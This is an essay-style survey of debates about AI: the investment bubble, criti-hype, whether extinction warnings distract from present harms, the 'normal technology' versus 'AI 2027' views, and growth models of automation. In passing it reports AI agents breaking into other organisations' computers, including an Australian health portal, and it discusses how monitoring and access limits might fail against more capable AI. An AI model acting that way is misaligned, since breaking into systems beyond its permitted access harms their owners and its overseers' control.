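Marcus has warned since August 2023 that generative AI might be a financial dud. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), he argues that the leading companies train similar models on similar data, so none can keep a lead for long and they compete on price, which leaves little profit to pay for training. He cites a report that the Claude 5.5 family alone cost $10 billion to develop. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026), Anthropic took in $17 billion in that quarter, twelve times as much as a year earlier, but made an operating loss of $567 million.

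凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026) cites the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that the United States will spend over $10 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032. That bet averages about 3.6% of GDP a year, a larger effort than building the railways, the electricity grid or the internet.

The International Monetary Fund worries about how the AI industry is financed. Technology companies invest in AI developers, which spend the money renting those companies' data centres. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, and the developer spends it on the cloud company's computers, the cloud company reports $10 billion of sales though no outside customer has paid for anything. This works if outside customers turn up later. If they don't, the developer can't pay for the capacity it has ordered, and whoever lent money to build that capacity may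 not be repaid.

A growing share of the money is borrowed. According to ETV Bharat's *AI Boom Could Trigger Sharp Equity Market Correction* (2026), these large companies' share of new investment-grade bonds, the safer kind of corporate debt, has risen from under 1% to 10% in two years. The Irish Times' *International Monetary Fund warns of AI-driven market correction in global economy* (2026) quotes the IMF's warning that AI now accounts for a large share of both the stock and credit markets. A crash would therefore hurt even people who have never used a chatbot. Households with shrinking pension funds would spend less, firms would cancel building projects, and countries that export chips and servers would lose orders. South Korea's September exports were more than 80% higher than a year earlier, largely because of the boom.

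*IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026) presents a scenario, not a forecast, in which disappointing productivity or profits cause AI investment to collapse. In this scenario, world output falls by 1.1% by 2028 and American output by 1.8%. The IMF doesn't expect even this to cause a global recession. The collapse would not be ruinous, but the American loss would be larger than Acemoglu's upper estimate of what AI will add to GDP in a decade.

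Share prices did fall sharply in the autumn. The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* reports that the technology-heavy Nasdaq fell 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record. An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* On 16 November, Marcus wrote in *Game over, man* (2026) that the bubble seemed to have popped and that Anthropic would have trouble selling its shares that Thursday.

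Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The shares fell below the offer price within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45% above it. The Nasdaq, however, was slightly lower that day than after the crash of 5 November. Marcus admits that high valuations had already lasted much longer than he expected. He may still be right about the bubble, but three years of early warnings show how hard it is to predict when a bubble will burst.

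### Why a bubble reveals little about the technology

Investors can lose heavily on a technology that proves useful. British railway shares collapsed in the late 1840s, but passengers kept using the lines that shareholders had paid for. The Nasdaq lost more than three-quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002, while the number of people using the internet kept growing. Marcus told 아시아경제 that the dot-com investors were right about the technology but wrong about the timing, and he expects AI to succeed eventually too.

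If he is right about price wars, AI could matter a great deal while its makers earn nothing. When no company can keep a lead, competition drives prices down, and the benefits go to customers. Lower prices also help AI spread faster. Predicting that OpenAI will go bankrupt is therefore different from predicting that AI will have little effect on the economy.

None of this proves that the technology will succeed. Marcus also mentions NFTs, digital certificates of ownership that people bought in a frenzy, which left behind nothing as lasting as a railway. A crash could also slow AI, because training a leading model costs billions of dollars and chips go out of date within years, whereas a railway embankment lasts for generations.

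The market's movements in November are poor evidence about AI's abilities. Marcus attributes the fall partly to the US midterm elections and partly to the departure of Jensen Huang, who as head of the chip maker Nvidia had financed many of its customers. Neither event made any model less capable. Marcus also notes that the Riemann proof, which arrived the same month, hardly moved Anthropic's expected share price, because proving theorems doesn't widen profit margins.

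### Criti-hype

Bender and Hanna's third claim is that people who predict ruin are helping to sell AI. Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, called this pattern *criti-hype* in his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*. The critic accepts a company's boasts about how powerful its product is, but says that this power is terrible rather than wonderful. For example, if an advertising firm tells its clients that it can steer what millions of people want, a critic who warns that the firm controls minds supports its sales pitch without asking whether the adverts work.

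Warnings about job losses fit the claim that predictions of ruin are part of the hype. Willison (2025) quotes the writer Cory Doctorow's account of what AI companies promise investors: employers will replace a worker with AI, keep half of the worker's salary and give the other half to the AI company. On this account, anyone who warns of mass unemployment is repeating the companies' pitch to investors. Futurism's *AI Expert Says It's Time to Stop Freaking Out* quotes Marcus's similar suspicion about executives who predict that AGI will take people's jobs: "maybe they just want you to drive up the valuations of their companies".

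An essay in The Wire Science extends the suspicion to warnings of extinction, asking why AI's creators would raise the alarm about their own creation. One answer it offers is that companies find it cheaper to discuss a hypothetical threat than to deal with the harm they are already doing. Bender and Hanna also allege hypocrisy. In a passage quoted by Eye magazine, they say that people truly worried about humanity's future would be campaigning to cut carbon emissions, but that they see instead a "mad dash towards ever-larger models" that use ever more energy.

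Vinsel's idea gives readers a good test for lazy criticism, which is whether the critic has any evidence besides the seller's word. When Schumer held his forum in 2023, many warnings about AI had little other evidence behind them. By late 2026 outsiders had checked some of the claims. METR had examined Anthropic's internal data, Lean had checked the Riemann proof, and the Australian government was dealing with an agent that had broken into its health insurance portal. A warning based on such evidence isn't criti-hype, though it may still be wrong.

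### What a seller's motive can and cannot show

If a company would call its product dangerously powerful whether or not that was true, its statement is not evidence either way. Someone who thought the claim 10% likely before hearing it should still think it 10% likely afterwards, because a motive for making the claim doesn't make it less likely to be true.

It is also unclear whether AI companies benefit from warnings of ruin. Companies don't normally advertise that their products may kill everyone. Vague remarks about AI's power may attract investors, but a documented failure of control, such as the break-ins by OpenAI's agents, is more likely to bring lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. The IMF lists incidents involving advanced AI models among the events that could set off a crash in AI shares.

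Many of the people who warn of ruin have nothing to sell. Two of the guests at Schumer's forum, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, are university researchers, though the others included an Anthropic founder and an OpenAI executive. Yudkowsky wants governments to shut down AI development worldwide, which is hard to see as promotion. A shutdown would also save the energy that Bender and Hanna want to save, so their charge of hypocrisy applies to companies that warn about AI while building it, not to people who want development to stop.

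Some people who warn of ruin also scorn the hype. *From AI boom to economic bust*, an Oxford researcher's essay in The Korea Times, calls the predicted growth boom "an illusion, if not a delusion" and expects the bubble to burst. It also warns of an AI-engineered pandemic and of agents that escape human control. Someone who publicly predicts a bust is very unlikely to be giving these warnings to raise valuations.

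Sceptics have interests too, but that is no reason to discount their arguments. *The AI Con* costs £22, and Marcus ends his posts with a button inviting people to subscribe.

### Whether stories of extinction distract people from present harms

The claim about distraction is easier to test because it predicts that people who hear more about extinction will worry less about problems such as bias and lost jobs. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today.

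For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI threatening humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

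As intended, participants who read the frightening headlines rated AI's capability to cause existential harm higher than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They also rated its capability to cause immediate harm higher rather than lower, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third is too uncertain to be strong evidence. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

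The second experiment did suggest some distraction, as readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of comparisons, this just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third and largest experiment found no such drop, and its estimate was slightly positive. Most of the evidence therefore goes against the claim that warnings of extinction distract people from immediate harms.

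These experiments measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines. Bender and Hanna are at least as concerned about senators. A survey respondent can worry about a new risk without worrying less about others, but senators have limited time, and the minutes that Schumer's guests spent on p(doom) couldn't be spent on face recognition. Researchers also have to choose what to study. Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises Vinsel's complaint in 2024 that academics who denounce the harms of technology often study the latest hyped invention instead of the things that are hurting people now. Hoes and Gilardi didn't test whether discussion of long-term risks draws hearings, grants or newspaper space away from present ones. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes says only that such discussion doesn't "automatically" come at the expense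 of present risks.

Talk of extinction may not be a very effective way to distract the public from AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that it has failed to produce lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death, while concern rises when campaigners talk about those other subjects.

The two kinds of worry often concern the same events. In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (2026), Marcus lists deepfake pornography, phishing scams and the wave of computer break-ins in October as harms that AI is doing now. The agent's break-in to the Australian portal belongs on that list and is also an early, minor example of what Christiano fears. A rule requiring companies to report such incidents promptly would help people with either worry.

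## The case that AI will matter greatly but change society gradually

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over several decades, while people stay in control of it. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, compares AI to electricity. They may still look like natural allies of Marcus and Bender, because they used to write *AI Snake Oil*, a newsletter that exposed dubious and harmful AI products.

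Narayanan and Kapoor reject both kinds of AI criticism. They consider the idea of ruin through superintelligence incoherent as people usually describe it. They also reject the view that AI is economically insignificant, though it may be hard to tell that view from their own over the next ten years. If Acemoglu is right that AI will add 1.5% to GDP by the mid-2030s, that could be most of its effect or the start of a much larger one. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor deny being AI sceptics and say their expectations about work are towards the aggressive end of the range among economists.

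By calling AI "normal", Narayanan and Kapoor mean that people should treat it like other powerful technologies, and not like a rival species. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, the interviewer Yascha Mounk objects that something on the scale of electricity still feels pretty abnormal. Narayanan and Kapoor still expect troubles like those of the Industrial Revolution, such as inequality and worse working conditions, and worry about these more than about catastrophes. Their essay is partly a recommendation, which makes it harder to test, because the advice might have been good even if companies handed control to AI and proved the forecast wrong.

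### Four stages, each with its own speed

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a discovery to its effect on society into four stages. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) illustrates the stages with software.

| Stage | What happens | In software |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers find methods that make AI more capable | Better language models |
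| Innovation | Companies turn the methods into products | Coding agents |
| Adoption | People and firms decide to use the products | Programmers learn what to hand over to an agent |
| Diffusion | Use spreads, and workplaces, habits and laws change to suit it | Perhaps firms write their own software and stop buying it |

(Other writers often use "diffusion" for everything that happens after invention.)

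The argument allows for very fast invention, because most of AI's benefits and harms come when people use it. The stages after invention are slower, and developers often return to an earlier stage when problems appear in a later one.

Innovation is slow when developers have to learn from real use. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself, since a bad move in a practice game harms no one. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, but a mistake on the road can kill someone, so companies could only expand their trials gradually, over more than two decades. Offices have a milder version of the problem. Much of what an AI would need to know is in employees' heads or in confidential files, so each firm may have to teach it separately.

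Institutions also adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One clue it relied on was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and by then the doctor had usually noticed the problem. Failures like this make institutions careful, and regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration add their own requirements. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about people, such as estimating who will commit a crime, and found that most still rely on decades-old statistical methods.

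Diffusion is the slowest stage, and their main example is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove all the machines through gears and belts. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric one and gained very little, because everything else stayed the same. The large gains came when they realised that wires can take power anywhere, so they could arrange the machines in the order of the work, as an assembly line. That meant new buildings, new ways of training and hiring workers, and new labour laws. The economic historian Paul David found that electricity barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station.

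In this comparison, a firm that gives every clerk a chatbot and changes nothing else is like a factory that only replaced its steam engine with an electric motor. Narayanan says firms have hardly started to reorganise work around AI, even in software.

### Why high test scores may change little

AI companies usually report progress as scores on *benchmarks*, or standard tests. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam. But the exam mostly tests knowledge, which language models retrieve well, while much of a lawyer's work is making judgements on which competent people disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, generally, the easier a task is to grade, the less it resembles professional work.

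A score also leaves out how an AI fails. Suppose an agent processes invoices and gets 70% of them right. If it always succeeds on the same kinds of invoice, the firm can give it those and leave the rest to people, but if it fails at random, someone has to check them all. Most benchmarks would give the agent the same score in both cases. Narayanan's team measured reliability separately in models that three leading companies released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply in that time, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

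Newer models can be more intelligent without being more useful. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz judges that GPT-6.2 Astra is intelligent but has regressed in many kinds of usefulness, and he mostly uses Claude Opus 5.5 instead.

When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, many became more sympathetic to the normal technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that these people might have misunderstood the view, which predicts slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly. By the same reasoning, they said, a breakthrough shouldn't count against it. This is consistent, but it means the best evidence against their view would have to come from the economy, where evidence accumulates slowly.

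### Why they expect people to stay in control

Narayanan and Kapoor think the fair comparison is between AI and people who use AI. In chess, a person working with a machine does no better than the machine alone, because fast calculation decides the game. They believe few real tasks are like that. For instance, chance limits how well anyone can predict an election, and they think trained teams with simple software are already close to that limit. They also predict that AI won't be much better than people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

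AI Futures Project, which produced "AI 2027", answered the essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that there is no reason why the limit should lie exactly where today's best humans are. Someone writing in 1980 might have put the limit of political forecasting at the level of professional pundits, whom superforecasters later surpassed.

To keep AI under control, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer methods from other kinds of engineering: giving a system access only to what its task requires, monitoring it for unusual behaviour, cutting it off automatically when it crosses a limit, and making its actions reversible. They don't want a person to approve every action, because people would soon approve everything without looking, or lose business to less careful rivals. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of telling AI what to do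 and supervising it.

Narayanan thinks this is already happening in software. Programmers decide what to build, write the code, test it, fit it into customers' systems and take responsibility for it. He estimates that writing the code was only about a third of the job before AI. If AI did that third instantly and nothing else changed, the job would take two-thirds as long, so a programmer would get at most 1.5 times as much done. He compares such workers to crane operators, who control the machine while it does the lifting.

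They also expect badly controlled AI to be bad for business. Among the companies developing self-driving cars, Waymo was careful and now leads, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But they concede that social media is a counterexample, partly because it is much harder to trace a social harm to an app than a crash to a car.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before giving it any real power. This argument is less reassuring after 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers and OpenAI still released a more capable model within months. Companies don't always wait for a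 system to behave well before they build a stronger one, although the damage so far has been limited.

The AI Futures Project objects that people used the same reasoning about COVID-19 in early 2020, when predicting a pandemic still required unproven assumptions. It accepts that monitoring and access limits are useful while AI is roughly as capable as people, but expects them to fail against much more capable AI. Even an intelligence agency with excellent computer security has to make sure its own staff aren't working for the enemy.

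### AI that adapts itself to the job

A capable AI might redesign the factory around it, which an electric motor couldn't do. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis by the software entrepreneur Steve Newman, suggests that AI might adapt itself to the job, whereas firms had to restructure jobs to suit earlier technologies. For example, it might learn a firm's habits by reading its emails. Newman adds that start-ups or lightly regulated countries could adopt AI quickly and outcompete more cautious rivals.

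This weakens the comparison with electricity considerably. People spent some of the 40 years working out how to use the new technology, and AI could help with that. But it couldn't do much to shorten the time voters take to accept a new law or a drug's side effects take to appear in patients.

The AI Futures Project also thinks Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the wrong adopters. Hospitals took years to buy sepsis software, but doctors started using ChatGPT without waiting for their hospitals. One study found that 76% of doctors used it for clinical decisions. Another found that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

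Besides, "AI 2027" requires only AI companies, governments and armed forces to adopt AI quickly. AI companies face little regulation and know the technology better than anyone. METR's later findings at Anthropic support this part of the reply, since the company's own use of AI seems to have sped up its research. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explicitly leaves out military AI, which is a large gap in an argument about whether people will keep control.

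The forecasters also don't accept that learning from real use must take decades. A teenager learns to drive in a few months, so they think self-driving cars took so long because today's AI needs far too many examples. But a teenager has also spent 16 years learning how objects and people move. Even a car that learned quickly would have to drive an enormous number of miles before anyone could establish that it causes fewer fatal crashes than people do, because such crashes are rare.

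In their guide, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor answered the claim that AI is being adopted quickly by saying that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new ability overnight, but we can't tell from this how much they use it or what for. Nearly a year after ChatGPT began to offer reasoning models, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. The American Medical Association found that most doctors use AI, but its survey counted the transcription of dictated notes as use. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, compared with 11% the year before. This gap suggests that the results of such surveys depend heavily on what they ask.

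Narayanan and Kapoor also dismiss a popular chart of ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, because those were curious people trying something famous. A year later, they say, it had only 200 million. Their choice of dates was selective. A month after their guide appeared, Tech.eu published *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman*. Still, the number of users doesn't measure how much they have changed the way they work. The historian Lee Vinsel sides with Narayanan and Kapoor, arguing in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026) that people are taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

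The guide argues that recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its own design, can't overcome outside obstacles. Narayanan's favourite example is a new cancer drug, which can need 10 to 15 years of trials on thousands of patients no matter who invented it. But the guide acknowledges in a footnote that its whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement. The guide also says that the economic and safety arguments barely overlap, so a reader can accept one without the other. For example, someone could expect offices to change slowly and still fear what an AI company might build in the meantime.

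### What the two sides agreed on

In July 2025, people from both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find hardly any. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint paper, which the teams behind both works revised until they could all sign it. Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

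Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. When AI takes over one task, people will move to another, and industries will hand over work gradually as they come to trust it. (The "AI 2027" authors add that this may stop being true somewhat before strong AGI.)

Both also agree that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal. A worker who loses a task to today's AI can switch to one that AI does badly, but strong AGI would by definition learn the new task better than the worker could. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if it arrived that soon, their view would have failed or stopped being useful. Their case for gradual change therefore depends on their claim that nobody will build strong AGI soon.

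Everyone who signed agrees that alignment is unsolved, that tests will often miss misaligned behaviour, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They don't want AI to have autonomous control over nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. Even those who doubt there will be a rapid, secret jump in capability agree that one would be dangerous.

The main remaining disagreement is whether a company could build strong AGI in a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think ability depends on the surroundings as well as the system, so an AI that has never worked in a hospital can't yet do everything a nurse does. It would have to learn from long experience in one kind of workplace after another. They expect people to remain better than AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. "AI 2027" predicts that companies will automate AI research first, after which the AI would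 improve fast enough to master other kinds of work. Which side is right depends largely on whether the skills a model learns on gradable tasks carry over to messy work it has never practised.

### How the shared expectations fared in 2026

The joint paper said AI might match or beat human experts on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, perhaps even on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3. Progress has been at least that fast. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes GPT-6.2 Astra's official ARC-AGI-3 scores in November 2026 as 100% with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one.

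The signatories also thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. It had not arrived by December 2026, but not all of them still expect it to take until 2029. The signatories who wrote "AI 2027" had agreed "only barely", with median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, and their group has since moved its forecasts much earlier because of METR's report.

A third expectation in the joint paper, that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, has already failed in mathematics. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #189* that OpenAI's October release included solutions to 90 of the top 500 open mathematical problems, after an average of about three hours of computing on each question.

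In his July talk, Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere near the sudden insights of great scientists, with a few possible exceptions in narrow fields. Three months later, OpenAI's model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about which problems computers can solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who worked on the conjecture for years, as saying the proof introduces a completely new construction. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that mathematics needs no experiments and that a computer can check the answers. That supports their claim about medicine or economics, but creativity in mathematics looks much more within reach of AI than Narayanan suggested.

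Their own team had tested AI agents on research that is harder to grade. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both.

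*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post on the pair's renamed newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, describes what went wrong. The agents had some impressive ideas but dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats and continued in the same direction. Both runs ended with more than half of the budget for AI use unspent.

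Two papers are a tiny sample. The judges knew they were reading AI's work and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for one side of this debate, and they recruited some collaborators who disagree with them. Even so, the result fits METR's finding that AI mainly assists human researchers at Anthropic.

The joint paper also predicted that AI would speed up AI research, "but not dramatically so". It is debatable whether the doubling that METR found at Anthropic is dramatic, but it surprised even the "AI 2027" team. Kapoor and Narayanan plan to repeat their test regularly. If agents begin to pass it, one of the main obstacles the two see between fast coding and self-improving AI will be gone.

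## Whether greater capability turns into economic transformation

Narayanan and Kapoor think laboratories could race ahead while most workplaces change slowly. Growth models can show how much a few slow parts would hold back a whole economy, but their answers vary enormously. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, list what standard models allow: slower growth than today, a lasting step up like that of the Industrial Revolution, growth that keeps accelerating, or even infinite output by a finite date. (Infinite output is impossible. It means that growth would speed up until it hit some limit that the model leaves out, such as the supply of energy.)

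In Moll and Imas's baseline, the economy grows 4–5% a year even if AI's abilities explode. They agree that standard theory allows double-digit growth, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years because they doubt that the real economy meets the conditions for it.

### How growth could explode

Usually, each extra machine adds less output than the one before. A bakery with ten bakers and ten ovens gains little from an eleventh oven, because nobody is free to use it. Because of these *diminishing returns*, a country can't grow richer forever just by buying equipment.

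Machines that could do the bakers' work, and also build more machines, would remove this limit. Suppose each of them makes goods worth its own price every year. An economy with 100 such machines that spends 20% of its output on new ones gains 20, loses perhaps five to wear and tear, and ends the year with 115. It grows by 15% that year and every year after, even if nobody invents anything. In general:

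> growth rate = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wear out

To transform the economy, machines must be cheap as well as able to replace people. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) assume the same rates of investment and wear for the United States, where buildings and equipment are worth about two and a half years of output. Each dollar of capital therefore produces about 40 cents of output a year. If self-running machines produced no more than that, the formula would give growth of only 3%, and reaching 10% would require 75 cents per dollar of capital.

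Research can make the machines cheaper. If an invention halves their price, the same 20% of output buys 40 new machines instead of 20, and growth rises from 15% to 35%. Good ideas tend to get harder to find, which normally limits this process. But if AI does the research, a richer economy can buy more researchers just as it buys more machines, and the growth rate may keep rising.

### Why the last tasks decide

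The machines in that example do everything. Most of the disagreement is about an economy in which they do nearly everything.

Whether greater capability transforms the economy depends a lot on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how readily people use more of one thing in place of another when its relative price falls. At an elasticity of 0.5, tasks are poor substitutes for one another, and a task that becomes 10% cheaper is used only about 5% more, so people spend less on it. At an elasticity of 1, spending on the task stays the same.

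Suppose people do all the work, the elasticity is 0.5, and AI becomes infinitely productive at 20% of tasks, measured by their share of costs. Output then behaves like the number of trips a driver can make in a day. If a fifth of the driving time disappears, each trip takes 80% as long, and the driver can make 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times as many. So output rises by 25%, and further progress on those tasks adds nothing. If the displaced workers move to the other tasks, each of those gets 1.25 times as many workers, and output rises by about 56% (1.25 × 1.25 ≈ 1.56).

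| Tasks at which AI is infinitely productive | Output if displaced workers stay idle | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.56 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 400 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 100% | no limit | no limit |

If displaced workers stay idle, automating the first half of all tasks only doubles output, while going from 95% to 99% automation multiplies it by five. The last few tasks therefore matter far more than the first ones, and more still when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is lower. Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3, at which infinite productivity in 95% of the economy raises output only 3.6 times if the other inputs stay fixed. In their examples, infinitely productive software would raise US output by less than 1%, and infinitely productive AI in all office and other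 mental work, about a third of GDP, would raise it by 18%.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) connects this with the economist William Baumol's observation that as farming became more productive, its share of the economy shrank, and people spent more on services that had hardly improved. Growth then depends on whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve". *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly, while people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

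But these figures only limit how far output can rise, not how fast. If output quadruples over 40 years, it grows about 3.5% a year; if it quadruples over ten, it grows 15% a year. An economy with serious bottlenecks could therefore have a decade of double-digit growth if AI took over half of all work at almost no cost and displaced workers soon became useful in the other half.

Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a model in which growth can pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, though passing 30% a year takes 50–70%. Epoch's researchers were surprised that growth accelerated so early. A simple calculation suggests why it might. Automating 30% of tasks would double output if workers moved to the remaining tasks, and doubling within four years is growth of 19% a year. This result depends mostly on the change happening quickly and on workers moving. Both are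 hard to achieve, and an accountant, for example, can't become an electrician in a month.

### What past automation suggests

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how quickly machines have taken over tasks. They asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks that people once did in several American industries and in the private business sector as a whole, and to estimate how far firms had automated each one over the decades. By this measure, machines did 33% of such tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Yet the share of income going to owners of capital rose only from 35% to 42%. People still earned most of the income by doing the remaining fifth of the tasks, as one would expect if those tasks were bottlenecks.

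They then calculated what would have happened if firms had kept improving their machines but had automated no new tasks after 1950. About 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. So most of the gain came from giving machines more tasks, because machines improve faster than people do. On this evidence, a model that keeps improving at mathematics would have a limited effect until AI takes over other kinds of work too.

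Jones and Tonetti use these estimates to simulate the future in two ways. In one, AI continues the pattern of the whole private sector, where machines have improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are just 13% higher than they would be if growth never sped up. In the other, machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 points faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040, and becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. (This simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the usual American rate.)

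Whether growth eventually explodes depends on a feedback number, Φ. When total output grows by 1%, the extra research and automation it pays for raise output per person by Φ%. Above 1, growth accelerates without limit, and below 1 it settles down. Their approximation is

> Φ ≈ (0.5% + 1.43 × *x*) / 3%

where *x* is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5% is the rate at which people improve, and 3% is the growth of total output at the start. The 1.43 comes from the elasticity of 0.3, as 1 / (1 − 0.3). For the private sector *x* is 1.7%, which gives a Φ of almost exactly 1. For the computer industry it is 4%, and Φ is about 2.

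So the American economy has been close to the threshold all along. Raising the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.5, with everything else unchanged, would turn 1.43 into 2 and raise the private-sector Φ to 1.3, enough for growth to explode. But by the paper's rough formula for the timing, an economy growing at 2% would take more than 160 years to reach that explosion. In the slower simulation, never automating the last 3% of tasks also makes no visible difference for the next 75 years. For anyone alive today, the speed of automation matters more than whether growth would eventually explode.

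That speed is also the least certain part of the work. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate the rate of past automation, which they call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate was half ChatGPT's estimate, their minimum estimate of machines' advantage over people in the private sector falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. They chose the 0.5% for human improvement by introspection. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) points out that the same model produces explosive growth or business as usual depending on its assumptions. Its author, who is sceptical about explosive growth, thinks arguments of this kind are too weak to change many minds.

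Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that AI may change the quantities that Jones and Tonetti take from history. This is a serious problem for the slower simulation. An engineer who automated welding in 1970 had to start again to automate painting, whereas a general-purpose AI that gets better at planning may take on many tasks at once. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes a similar objection to the faster simulation. In a newer version, growth reaches 13% by 2040, but the blog's author expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow.

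### What automated research would have to achieve

In Jones and Tonetti's model, research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so machines take over research no faster than other work. However, AI companies are trying to automate their own research first. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this by giving each field of research its own degree of automation and letting progress in one field help the others. For example, better chips speed up software research, and better software helps engineers design chips.

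They find that growth explodes if two kinds of feedback together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Advances in one field help research in others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite output within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if task automation advances fast enough.

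Six years is far shorter than Jones and Tonetti's 40, but much of the difference between the two pairs of assumptions lies in the condition about speed. METR found that people still direct most research at Anthropic, so even software research is some way from full automation. The 5% elsewhere includes fields in which experiments take months and can't be run on a computer, so it may be harder to reach than it sounds.

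Even people who expect AI to transform the economy disagree about how much research matters. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that formal R&D contributes less to productivity than people assume, and that R&D jobs are harder to automate than they look. A company also captures only part of the value of its discoveries, so it has less reason to use its AI for research. On this view, AI would produce most of its economic gains by doing ordinary work. Growth could still be very fast, but only after AI had spread into ordinary workplaces.

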